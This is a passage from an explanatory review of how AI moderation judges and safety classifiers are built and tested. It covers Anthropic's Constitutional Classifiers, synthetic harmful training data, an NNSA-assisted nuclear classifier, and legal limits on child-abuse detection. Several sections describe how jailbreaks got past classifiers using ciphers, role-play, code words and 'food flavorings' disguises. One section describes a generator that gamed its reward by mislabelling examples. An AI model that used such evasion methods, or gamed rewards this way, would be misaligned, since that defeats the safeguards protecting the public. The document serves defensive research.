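| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the whole list right when given a full policy with exceptions and conditions. It did far better when the researchers had already gathered the exceptions and conditions relevant to each rule. A developer with a long policy could therefore split it into separate checks and repeat the relevant exceptions in each, but would have to run the judge many more times.

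These scores probably understate how well the judges did. Language models chose the official labels by majority vote, and experts agreed with more than 90% of those they reviewed. If even 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match the whole list only 72% of the time with 16 rules and 51% of the time with 33. Disagreement is smaller when rules are counted individually. Of the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the official labels marked as broken, the two disagreed on 10% for the simplest policies and 31% for the hardest.

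Many of the mistakes came from matching keywords. A judge might attribute a claim to the chatbot when the chatbot was only quoting or denying it, or apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit. Higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 considerably with the fictional concepts but barely with independent rules.

A judge's verdicts can also change with wording that doesn't alter a rule's meaning. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the safe questions in XSTest. Rewording the instructions reduced this to 49%, and swapping the letters that stood for the two answers reduced it to 33%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose only from 21% to 24% with the new wording. Both are small, older models. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that formatting can change verdicts on individual texts even when the overall score stays the same. After any edit, a developer should therefore also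 recheck texts that the edit was not supposed to affect.

*Case as Judge* (2026) avoids this sensitivity by comparing each new text with stored precedents. The label of each sufficiently similar precedent counts as a vote, and the operator changes the policy by relabelling precedents. The method needs no retraining, but it needs labelled cases, including harmful ones.

### Learning to apply a policy from a few hundred examples

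If a policy in the prompt is not enough, adding a modest number of labels may help a lot. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training models on three moderation tasks at Meta. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the answers in its training data. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers for each item, and training makes the better ones more likely.

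Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for one task and 200 for another) often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. The researchers describe this as needing more than 10 times fewer examples. The reduction matters because Meta's expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce only a few hundred labels a week.

The method scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same item. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

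A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model answers four times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. If three are correct, they each get an A of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training favours the correct answers. If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that item.

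This suggests training only on items where the model's answers vary. Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 items six times, and its verdicts differed on 61 of them. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set and 0.79 for the 566 items the model always got right. The claim of a 100-fold saving is based on this result.

The evidence for the 100-fold figure is much weaker than for the 10-fold one. The figure comes from one task and combines results from two models, Qwen3-8B for the filtering experiment and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the supervised comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen3-8B's best F1 on the same task is only 0.61, and the main text does not explain the difference. The team also started with 677 labelled items. Another team could label fewer by first finding the items with disagreement, which doesn't require labels, and then labelling only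 those.

### What went wrong with the rewards

Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts shortened its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became little more than "true" or "false". Factual errors seemed to become rarer, but mainly because the model made fewer statements. Models that had supervised fine-tuning before this training kept their reasoning orderly, but to support the expected label they often invented plausible arguments that had no basis in the policy.

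Liu and colleagues therefore combined four rewards with equal weight:

- **Accuracy:** the final verdict matches the expert label.
- **Format:** the reasoning and verdict have the required structure.
- **Length:** the answer falls within a target range.
- **Rubric:** the reasoning follows the policy and applies its criteria correctly, according to a language-model judge or human annotations.

For Qwen3-8B, the accuracy and format rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.49. Adding the length reward left it at 0.49, and then adding the rubric reward raised it to 0.61. The 95% intervals for 0.49 and 0.61 overlap, though Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by a similar amount. Even with all four rewards, both models had a precision of only 0.54. The rubric reward can also pass on errors from the judge that scores the reasoning.

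Reasoning also makes it harder for operators to set a threshold. The model has usually stated its conclusion before it gives its verdict, so the probability of "violation" is close to 0 or 1 even in doubtful cases. One remedy is to have the model reason several times and average the probabilities. If four attempts give 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97, the average of 0.74 shows that the case is uncertain. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision by up to 0.05, with little benefit beyond four attempts. On another, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59 when the model was asked for an initial verdict, then answers to specific questions about the evidence, and then a final verdict.

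### What the judge still has to know

Reinforcement learning may do little for a judge that lacks the necessary knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that it mainly made models more consistent at choosing correct answers they could already produce some of the time. A model that has never encountered a new slang term for a drug may pass every advertisement that uses the term. Its answers would all agree, so searching for disagreement among them would miss these advertisements too.

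A policy has the same limitation. It can forbid drug sales, but a judge that reads "fresh snow in tonight, message me" as a weather report will not apply the rule. The developer can add the term to the policy once someone notices it, and sellers can then switch to another. Web search might help a judge keep up with new terms, but in the study by Dong and colleagues it raised Kimi K2's category-averaged F1 only from 0.49 to 0.52. Search can also find only terms that someone has already explained online.

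Sometimes the missing information is about the speaker. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. A policy can make an exception for reclaimed uses, but a judge that sees only a short message may not be able to tell whether the exception applies.

A few paragraphs of policy can rarely supply the knowledge that specialist subjects require. *SafePro* (2026) tested judges on unsafe instructions for professional work. With a custom policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did much better than Qwen3Guard, a guard model with fixed categories, but larger general-purpose models were more accurate still. *SafePro* concludes that the guard models lacked specialist safety knowledge.

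A developer can put some of this knowledge into the policy as worked examples, and one guide, *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, recommends four to six. Testing the finished policy requires separate labelled texts, including harmful ones. If experts revise their rules until the judge agrees with the labels on all 50 items in the golden set, the perfect score partly reflects clauses written for those items and doesn't show whether the policy works on others.

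## Can machine-written harmful examples take the place of real ones?

A developer can give the policy to a language model rather than to the judge, have the model write examples of what the policy forbids and allows, and then train the judge on those examples. This provides thousands of training examples that nobody has to collect, but the developer needs a model that will write the harmful ones.

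Some laboratories have a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones, and they usually keep it in-house. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used one to train classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical weapons.

### From rules to training data

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, consist of two lists. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list covers subjects such as the chemistry of baking and school laboratory work. It also includes other crimes, such as phishing, because these classifiers should flag only content about chemical weapons. Some harmless entries, such as purifying natural gas, were chosen to resemble harmful ones.

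The researchers turned these lists into training data in four steps:

1. The helpful-only model wrote requests covering the categories on both lists.
2. It wrote harmful and harmless answers to those requests.
3. Another language model removed any refusals. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or wanders off the subject, and the researchers warn that such texts can make the classifiers worse.
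4. The team multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes.

They then trained one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the reply as it appears and stop a harmful answer partway through. The training data also included harmless text from contractors.

Sharma and colleagues report that adding the examples written from the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the classifiers trained without them still had the contractors' harmless text. Harmless examples help catch attacks because they affect where an operator can set the threshold. If a classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, the operator has to raise the threshold to let them through, and more attacks get through too.

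Classifiers also did better when they were built on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been through pretraining, rather than on the finished chatbot. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the chatbot a standard of harm that conflicted with the constitution, such as treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous.

Training classifiers on examples written from the rules also worked better than putting the rules in a prompt. The classifiers caught more attacks and added fewer refusals than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when prompted to act as a judge, even when its prompt included 32 worked examples.

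### How well the classifiers worked

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post on the same work, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

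The refusal figure comes from real users, while the attack figures come from prompts that combine known tricks. The team set aside 5,681 attempts that used tricks missing from the training data, but a machine-written test still can't show what a determined person would come up with.

Anthropic invited people to attack the system. In the first trial, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to use. Anthropic then opened a later version, covering chemical weapons, to the public for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included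 ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

(The automated grader in that trial was itself a prompted Claude model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, so even Anthropic had trouble with refusals when it used an ordinary model as a judge.)

The classifiers also tended to mistake difficult but harmless chemistry for harmful content. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. The smaller ones may have learned to recognise advanced chemistry from the training examples without learning enough to tell which of it is dangerous.

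### Reading the reply with its conversation

The original classifiers read the request and the reply separately, and attackers exploited this. A user could ask Claude to call its ingredients "food flavorings", and the reply, read alone, would look like a recipe. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the conversation so far. They needed no new kind of training data, because the existing request classifier worked well when they showed it the reply too.

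This increased the system's compute use by 50%, so the researchers added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute, so together the two use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's internal activations. The probe needs almost no extra compute because Claude has already produced those activations.

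People attacked each version. The table shows the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks, meaning those that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
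| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost clearly fell. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The team also changed the questions and rewards along the way. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system during these tests, although experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the version with two classifiers.

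Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

The newer classifiers may have been trained on attackers' exchanges as well as machine-written text. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers who were left out of the training data, which implies that other attackers were included. They also suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers further.

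### Building a dataset without a helpful-only model

Developers without a helpful-only model need another source of harmful replies. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a dataset of 34,248 items for training guard models. The researchers took prompts from existing collections and had Mistral-7B, an older open model, answer them. Mistral-7B often complied with harmful requests, which newer models usually refuse.

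This left the dataset with too few refusals, so a guard model trained on it might not learn that a chatbot's reply is safe when it declines a harmful request. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had a newer model, Gemma-2-27B, write 5,200 refusals in several styles, such as offering other help or explaining the possible consequences.

The labels caused a bigger problem because human annotators had judged each conversation as a whole, so they could mark one unsafe because of the request even if the chatbot had refused. The researchers had three language models judge the replies in conversations marked unsafe and took the majority verdict. The table shows the guard model's F1 on replies from two outside tests.

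| Training data | WildGuard test | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.757 | 0.883 |
| Without the added refusals | 0.771 | 0.847 |
| Also without the detailed harm categories | 0.753 | 0.789 |
| Also with whole-conversation labels on replies | 0.511 | 0.521 |

Adding refusals helped on one test and hurt slightly on the other. Labelling the replies themselves improved F1 by more than 0.24 on both tests. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to check the labels before writing more examples.

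For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues avoided WildGuard's training data because GPT-4 had generated 85% of it, and licence terms limit commercial use of such data. All the harmful replies in their own dataset came from one small model, which they name as a limitation.

NVIDIA used machine-written data more cautiously in a later guard model that also accepts images. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, use it to supplement categories of harm that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write about. In practice they use it mainly for refusals and jailbreaks, and it is the smallest source in their training mixture. Most of the training data comes from people or existing datasets, and 99% of the images in the human-labelled part are real photographs or text on a plain background.

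Machine-written material did not always save annotators work. In one arrangement, they received a written prompt with a description of a picture and had to find a real picture to match. They worked 25–30% more slowly than when they received real pictures and wrote the prompts themselves, because a matching picture was often hard to find.

Other developers use open models without refusal training, as Upadhayay and Behzadan did for X-Guard, or divide the writing among many models. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes using 74 open models to write pairs of similarly worded examples, one risky and one harmless. A judge trained on such pairs can't rely on alarming words, since they appear in both examples.

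### What a generator fails to imagine

Even a very large set of machine-written examples can leave out most of the ways people cause harm. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns that machine-written abuse reflects the generator's biases and safety limits, including a tendency to avoid writing certain kinds of harm. If a generator writes fluent insults but only vague threats, a judge trained on its output will learn to detect insults better than threats.

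Machine-written examples can be extremely repetitive. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compares human-written and machine-written data for training models to rewrite rude text politely. The human-written data contained 390 different insults. In Qwen3-32B's data, a single swear word appeared more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data. The model trained on human data scored 0.481 overall, and models trained on machine-written data scored up to 0.159 lower. Rewriting an insult is a different task from detecting one, but a judge trained on thousands of repetitions of the same few insults would probably also miss less common ones.

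Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tried to make a generator more varied by giving it many different speakers to imitate. They assembled about 457,000 short descriptions of people, then chose 2,285 that were as different from each other as possible. After a random first choice, each step adds the description i that maximises

min (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ), taken over all descriptions j already chosen,

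where eᵢ is an arrow of length 1 that represents the meaning of description i. In other words, the method finds the nearest chosen neighbour of every remaining description, then picks the description whose nearest neighbour is furthest away. Suppose four descriptions lie along a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the method uses ordinary distance. Starting from 0, it would choose 10 next and then 2. A random choice would usually take several from the cluster at the low end.

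Eight language models then wrote remarks in these speakers' voices about 34 groups of people. After filtering and labelling, the dataset had 791,000 items. The researchers selected 67,000 of these for training, balanced across the groups. Human-written datasets often cover groups very unevenly. In HateXplain, for example, the three most common target groups account for 44% of the labelled items and the ten least common for under 3%.

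Even this dataset depends on real harmful text. GPT-4o generated more than half of the speaker descriptions from hateful 4chan posts, describing the kind of person who would have written each one. The posts were not in the training data, but they determined which kinds of hateful speaker the generators could imitate. To do the same for a rarer harm, a developer would first need a collection of real cases.

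### When the label does not match the text

A model asked for a harmful example doesn't always produce one. *ShieldGemma* describes a prompt that asked for hate speech about chefs and stereotypes. The model wrote a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. The request is unkind, but it isn't hate speech under the policy, which defines hate speech by characteristics such as race, religion and disability. If the developers had labeled it hate speech because the prompt asked for hate speech, they would have trained their judge to flag complaints about chefs. Instead, three people rated each example, and the majority rating determined its label.

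Machine-written data removes the need for people to write harmful text, but someone may still have to read it to label it. Google's team reduced the reading by selecting 15,000 of 134,000 examples for labelling. They prioritized varied examples that an existing model classified with low confidence, much as OpenAI did with real traffic.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and write supposedly harmless examples that are too close to the forbidden categories. Sharma and colleagues improved their prototype of Constitutional Classifiers by also training it on attacks that a model had invented. They left such data out of the later chemical weapons version because its harmless examples had this flaw and would have made it harder for the classifier to separate harmful from harmless text.

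Searching for difficult examples makes wrong labels more likely. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, rewarded a generator for writing examples that their classifier got wrong. They wanted subtle cases, but the generator soon learned to write safe texts under the label "unsafe", or the reverse. This earned the same reward because the classifier's correct answers on these texts were counted as mistakes.

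Developers can find some wrong labels automatically by checking which items a classifier still gets badly wrong after several rounds of training. When Ilin and colleagues removed such items, F1 rose on all four of their test sets, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat. This method may also remove correctly labelled examples that are merely unusual, including examples of rare harms, which are the most useful to a judge.

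*BARRED* (2026) identifies getting varied examples and faithful labels as the two main difficulties in training a judge entirely on machine-written data. Its method starts with a policy and a few unlabelled examples and uses debate between models to refine the data. The resulting small judges were more accurate than both specialised guard models and much larger general-purpose models. However, the policies were custom ones for particular tasks, and success on them does not guarantee that a generator can write convincing examples of serious harm.

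### Testing on text that people wrote

The most direct evidence on real traffic is still OpenAI's 2022 experiment, in which machine-written examples barely improved self-harm detection, while real examples improved it greatly. Generators were much weaker then, so the gap may have narrowed.

*ShieldGemma* provides only weak evidence that training on machine-written data causes a drop in performance on real messages. Its models learned mainly from such data, and the 9-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.83 on machine-written prompts but 0.69 on the real user messages in ToxicChat. GPT-4, which did not have that training, dropped almost as much, from 0.81 to 0.68. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's ToxicChat score comes from another paper, but it suggests that ToxicChat is harder or that its labels follow a different standard.

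Ilin and colleagues also tested a small classifier on ToxicChat. They trained it first on existing datasets, including ToxicChat's own training messages, and then on 10,000 machine-written examples. The second round of training lowered its F1 from 0.69 to 0.57 but raised the area under its precision–recall curve from 0.74 to 0.78. The two can move in opposite directions because only F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a message. The classifier had become better at ranking harmful messages above safe ones, but its threshold was probably now wrong. A few hundred real, labelled messages might be enough to correct that, so a developer who trains on machine-written text should save any real examples for setting the threshold.

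Results are more encouraging for hate speech. Training on the *PersonaHate* data raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B on four outside benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.4%. One benchmark is machine-written, but the others contain posts from sites such as Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. The trained model beat Llama Guard 3, which has the same architecture, on three of the four benchmarks, including at least two of the human-written ones.

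Machine-written data can also help where real examples are scarce. Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, turned a handful of English examples into training data for Hindi and Vietnamese, changing the targets of the hate to suit each language. The resulting classifiers did about as well as ones trained on the real examples available, and sometimes better. There were few real examples in either language, which made those classifiers easier to match, but many developers face the same shortage. *ToxiLab* (2024) notes that earlier research on machine-written hate speech had mixed results, and reports that fine-tuning the generators made their output more reliable and varied.

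A small experiment in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) suggests that style may matter less than content. Models rewrote 200 harmful 4chan posts, and OpenAI's moderation service still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful. Tests on these pairs found no significant difference in how chatbots handled the originals and the rewrites. But each rewrite began with a real post, so a person had already supplied the idea. The researchers also did not train a judge on any of this text.

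These results support machine-written examples most strongly for hate speech, where generators were trained on many real examples and researchers can test against real posts. For chemical weapons, Anthropic could check on real traffic how often its classifiers interrupt innocent users, but it had no comparable sample of people trying to make weapons. Its evidence on recall therefore comes from machine-written attacks and from volunteers trying to win a prize.

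### Who can make the data, and who should have it

Few developers can afford to pay those volunteers. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first trial and $55,000 in the second. It also had a helpful-only version of a leading model and millions of real conversations to check for false alarms. A university group can download an open model that will write hateful posts, which may be enough for hate speech. For specialised harms, a weaker generator may write a protocol that sounds dangerous but would not work. A judge trained on such protocols could learn to recognise the subject, but probably not to tell a dangerous protocol from a harmless one.

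Outsiders also have trouble checking a laboratory's work. Sharma and colleagues published their chemical weapons constitution but, to protect the system, left out some details of the method. Ghosh and colleagues complain that Meta has not released the training data for its Llama Guard models, so other researchers can't improve on it.

Releasing harmful data would reduce this inequality, but it could also help attackers. Singh and colleagues warn that people could use the data to work out what a judge will and won't flag, to design jailbreaks, or to train models that write or disguise harmful content. They released their data anyway but asked users to treat it as sensitive, and they withheld some material for licensing and privacy reasons. Ghosh and colleagues planned to release theirs and monitor access to it.

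Gated access is a compromise in which the owner gives the data only to people who identify themselves, explain what they want it for and agree not to pass it on. This would deter casual misuse and let the owner warn users about errors or withdraw access from someone who breaks the rules, but the owner can't recall copies that people have already made. Gated access also favours applicants with a well-known employer, so an independent researcher or a small forum could still not get the data.

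The case for restricting access depends on what the examples contain. Bigots can already find hateful posts on 4chan, so a collection of them would give them little new, and releasing it widely could help many small forums. But a single correct weapons protocol could do serious damage even if few people saw it. The owner of such material could keep it private and let outside developers submit their judges for scoring. Developers would learn how many harmful texts their judge missed without seeing any of them, though it would be much harder to work out why it missed them.

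## What can be done when the harmful material is illegal or secret?

Much nuclear weapons information is classified, and possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime for almost everyone. The law therefore largely decides whether such material can be shared, a choice usually left to the owner of a dangerous text. Developers have built detectors for both kinds of material, but only with help from the few organisations allowed to hold real examples.

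### A classifier built from a list of warning signs

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic worked with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

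Neither side could show the other everything it knew. NNSA had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They therefore divided the work:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment to find out what dangerous help it might give.
2. Drawing on those tests, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it.
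3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
5. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

An indicator can describe a suspicious conversation without containing the secret. One hypothetical indicator is that the user wants to hide a purchase of uranium enrichment equipment from inspectors. A developer can apply this indicator without knowing how to enrich uranium.

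In preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. For these figures to be consistent, about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. If one real conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every harmful conversation. With the same error rate, a test with 100 harmless prompts would probably show no false alarms.

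A test like this can show that the classifier applies the list correctly to clear cases, and NNSA's check means that specialists agreed with the labels, but neither shows that the list is complete. NNSA may have had to leave out a warning sign because it would reveal a secret. That sign would then be missing from the classifier and probably from the test prompts, so the classifier could get a perfect score and still miss every conversation that showed it. NNSA could look for such gaps by writing prompts from classified knowledge, running them in its secure environment and telling Anthropic only how many the classifier missed. Anthropic's announcement does not mention such a test.

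The score would mean even less if the classifier had been trained on the prompts used to test it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but Anthropic describes using them only for testing.

Anthropic has since run the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, which it found "more complex and surprising" than the test data. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about them. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running and so couldn't have tailored their prompts to it. That is encouraging, but the testers were writing deliberately worrying prompts, and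 Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were. People can count the false alarms by reviewing flagged conversations, but finding the misses would mean searching everything the classifier passed, and some misses might look suspicious only to somebody with classified knowledge.

### Substitutes for child sexual abuse material

Anthropic could use a model to write examples about chemical weapons, but developers can't generate child sexual abuse images in the same way. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that it is illegal to create, possess or distribute these images, even if they are AI-generated.

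US law on wholly artificial images is narrower but hard for a researcher to rely on. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court treats such images as protected speech unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious value, so a researcher can't tell from the image alone whether it is legal.

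Platforms have long been able to detect known images without keeping copies. PhotoDNA, a widely used tool, converts each image into a string of characters, and the platform compares the strings of new uploads with those of known illegal images. This method doesn't work for new material. Rules that the UK regulator Ofcom finalised in November would also require large platforms to look for previously unseen material in public posts. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

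Developers can recognise new images by combining two detectors trained on legal material, one for sexual content and one that estimates age. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, tested the first kind at NASK, a Polish research institute. A NASK team called Dyżurnet receives public reports of illegal content and is allowed to hold the images. The table shows how often detectors with different training data correctly classified Dyżurnet's images as sexually explicit or not.

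| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adult pornography and ordinary photographs only | 70.99% |
| Dyżurnet's images only | 89.57% |
| Adult pornography and ordinary photographs, then Dyżurnet's images | 87.45% |
| Ordinary photographs and extra Dyżurnet images, then Dyżurnet's main set | 90.18% |

About 64% of the images in Dyżurnet's main set were explicit, so a detector that labeled every image explicit would have scored 64%. The detector trained only on legal substitutes scored only seven points higher. Adult pornography didn't help as a supplement either. Accuracy fell by two points when a detector was trained first on it and ordinary photographs. Gutfeter and colleagues suggest that the adult images followed a different definition of sexual content. Many were also near-identical frames from videos.

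Legal images were more useful for reducing false alarms. The detector trained only on Dyżurnet's images sometimes flagged close-ups of hands or photographs of people eating. When the researchers added ordinary photographs and the extra Dyżurnet images to its training data, its error rate on a public collection of everyday pictures fell from 1.6% to 0.8%.

Gutfeter and colleagues describe the age estimator but do not test it. Even a good estimator would lower the combined recall, because both detectors have to be right. If each detector caught 90% of what it should and their errors were independent, together they would catch 81%. The law also draws the line at an exact age, which nobody can determine from a face.

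Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) avoided images in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* by training a classifier on file paths, which give a file's name and the folders that contain it. Offenders often use a particular vocabulary in file names, and the paths are legal to hold. Project VIC, a non-profit that builds tools against this material, supplied about a million labelled paths from 55,312 storage systems. On storage systems not seen in training, the best classifier had a recall and a precision of about 94%.

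The recall figure covers several kinds of content. Of the 292,552 paths that counted as positive, only 33,901 were labeled as child sexual abuse material. Most of the others belonged to a category for exploitative images and images of people whose age is hard to determine. If all the missed paths were among the 33,901, recall for those would be only about 50%. That is unlikely, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

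False alarms varied greatly with the source of the file paths. Pereira and colleagues ran the classifier on harmless paths from public web pages. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 3% of Windows paths and 24% of Linux paths. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut these rates to 0.5% and 2%. The researchers expected recall to remain good at high thresholds but did not report those results.

The classifier also worked fairly well on disguised names. Its recall stayed above 80% when the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the characters in each path. They assumed that offenders would keep names readable because other offenders use them to identify the files. Someone who doesn't share files has no need for readable names, and a name like "IMG_0042" contains nothing the classifier can use.

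Using file paths spared the researchers from handling the material, but someone else still had to examine the files, because Project VIC's labels depend on what the files contained.

Some substitutes are much less like the real material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) uses images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in when testing safeguards for image generators. Such a test can show whether a safeguard suppresses one idea, but it may work better or worse on the illegal content. Mai and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when results from stand-ins carry over to the real material.

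### Who may test with the real thing?

The law can prevent developers from testing their safeguards as well as from collecting training data. The UK government wrote in its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI system could produce this material. They therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

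Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this by allowing a government minister to create a legal defence for people whom the government has authorised to test technology. The section came into force on June 29, 2026, but the defence itself requires further regulations. Mai and colleagues reported in November that it was not yet operational.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government left these details out of the Act so that it could change them as AI develops, though both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. One possible tester, according to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025), is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the web. Section 111 does not restrict authorisation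 to outside bodies, so the government could also let a company test its own model.

The defence can cover text as well as images, which matters for chatbots. The offences listed in the Act include possessing written guidance on abusing children. Lord Hanson, the responsible minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the wider power would extend to advice on grooming techniques.

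It may be less useful to someone building a judge. The Act defines testing as investigating whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to do so. An authorised tester could try to get such material out of a chatbot and see whether its judge stops the replies. Collecting illegal texts to train a judge, or running the judge on an existing collection to measure its recall, does not clearly fit this definition. A developer wanting to do either would probably still need to work with an organisation already allowed to hold the material.

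The United States has no comparable exemption for testing, according to Mai and colleagues. Some states have passed laws against tools made to produce abuse images, but none of these laws lets an approved organisation check whether a general-purpose system could produce such images.

### Building a detector without seeing the material

NNSA, Project VIC and Dyżurnet all kept the sensitive material to themselves and gave the developers a less dangerous substitute. The choice of substitute determined what the developers could not check for themselves.

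| Organisation with the material | What the developers received | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Risk indicators, example prompts and feedback on scores | Whether the list left out a warning sign |
| Project VIC | File paths with labels | Whether a label matched the file |
| Dyżurnet | Overall results from models run on its server | Why a model misjudged a restricted image |

Gutfeter and colleagues at NASK sent their models to an isolated server to be trained and tested on separate sets of restricted images, which only Dyżurnet's staff could view. They suspected that some labels were wrong but couldn't check them, so they repeated each test on ten different splits of the data. This reduces the influence of any one split, but it can't correct a mistake that the annotators made consistently.

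The researchers also couldn't examine the misses for a common cause, but the organisation that holds the material can help by reporting errors in more detail. Suppose a text judge misses 40 of 200 illegal messages. If staff report that 30 of the 40 used coded language and that the judge failed to apply the same rule each time, the developer can rewrite that rule without reading the messages.

This arrangement requires a model that can run on the organisation's own server. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer can send it there with a written policy. If a judge runs only on its provider's computers, staff would have to send the illegal messages to the provider, which defeats the purpose of an isolated server. To avoid this, the provider would have to give the organisation a copy of the model.

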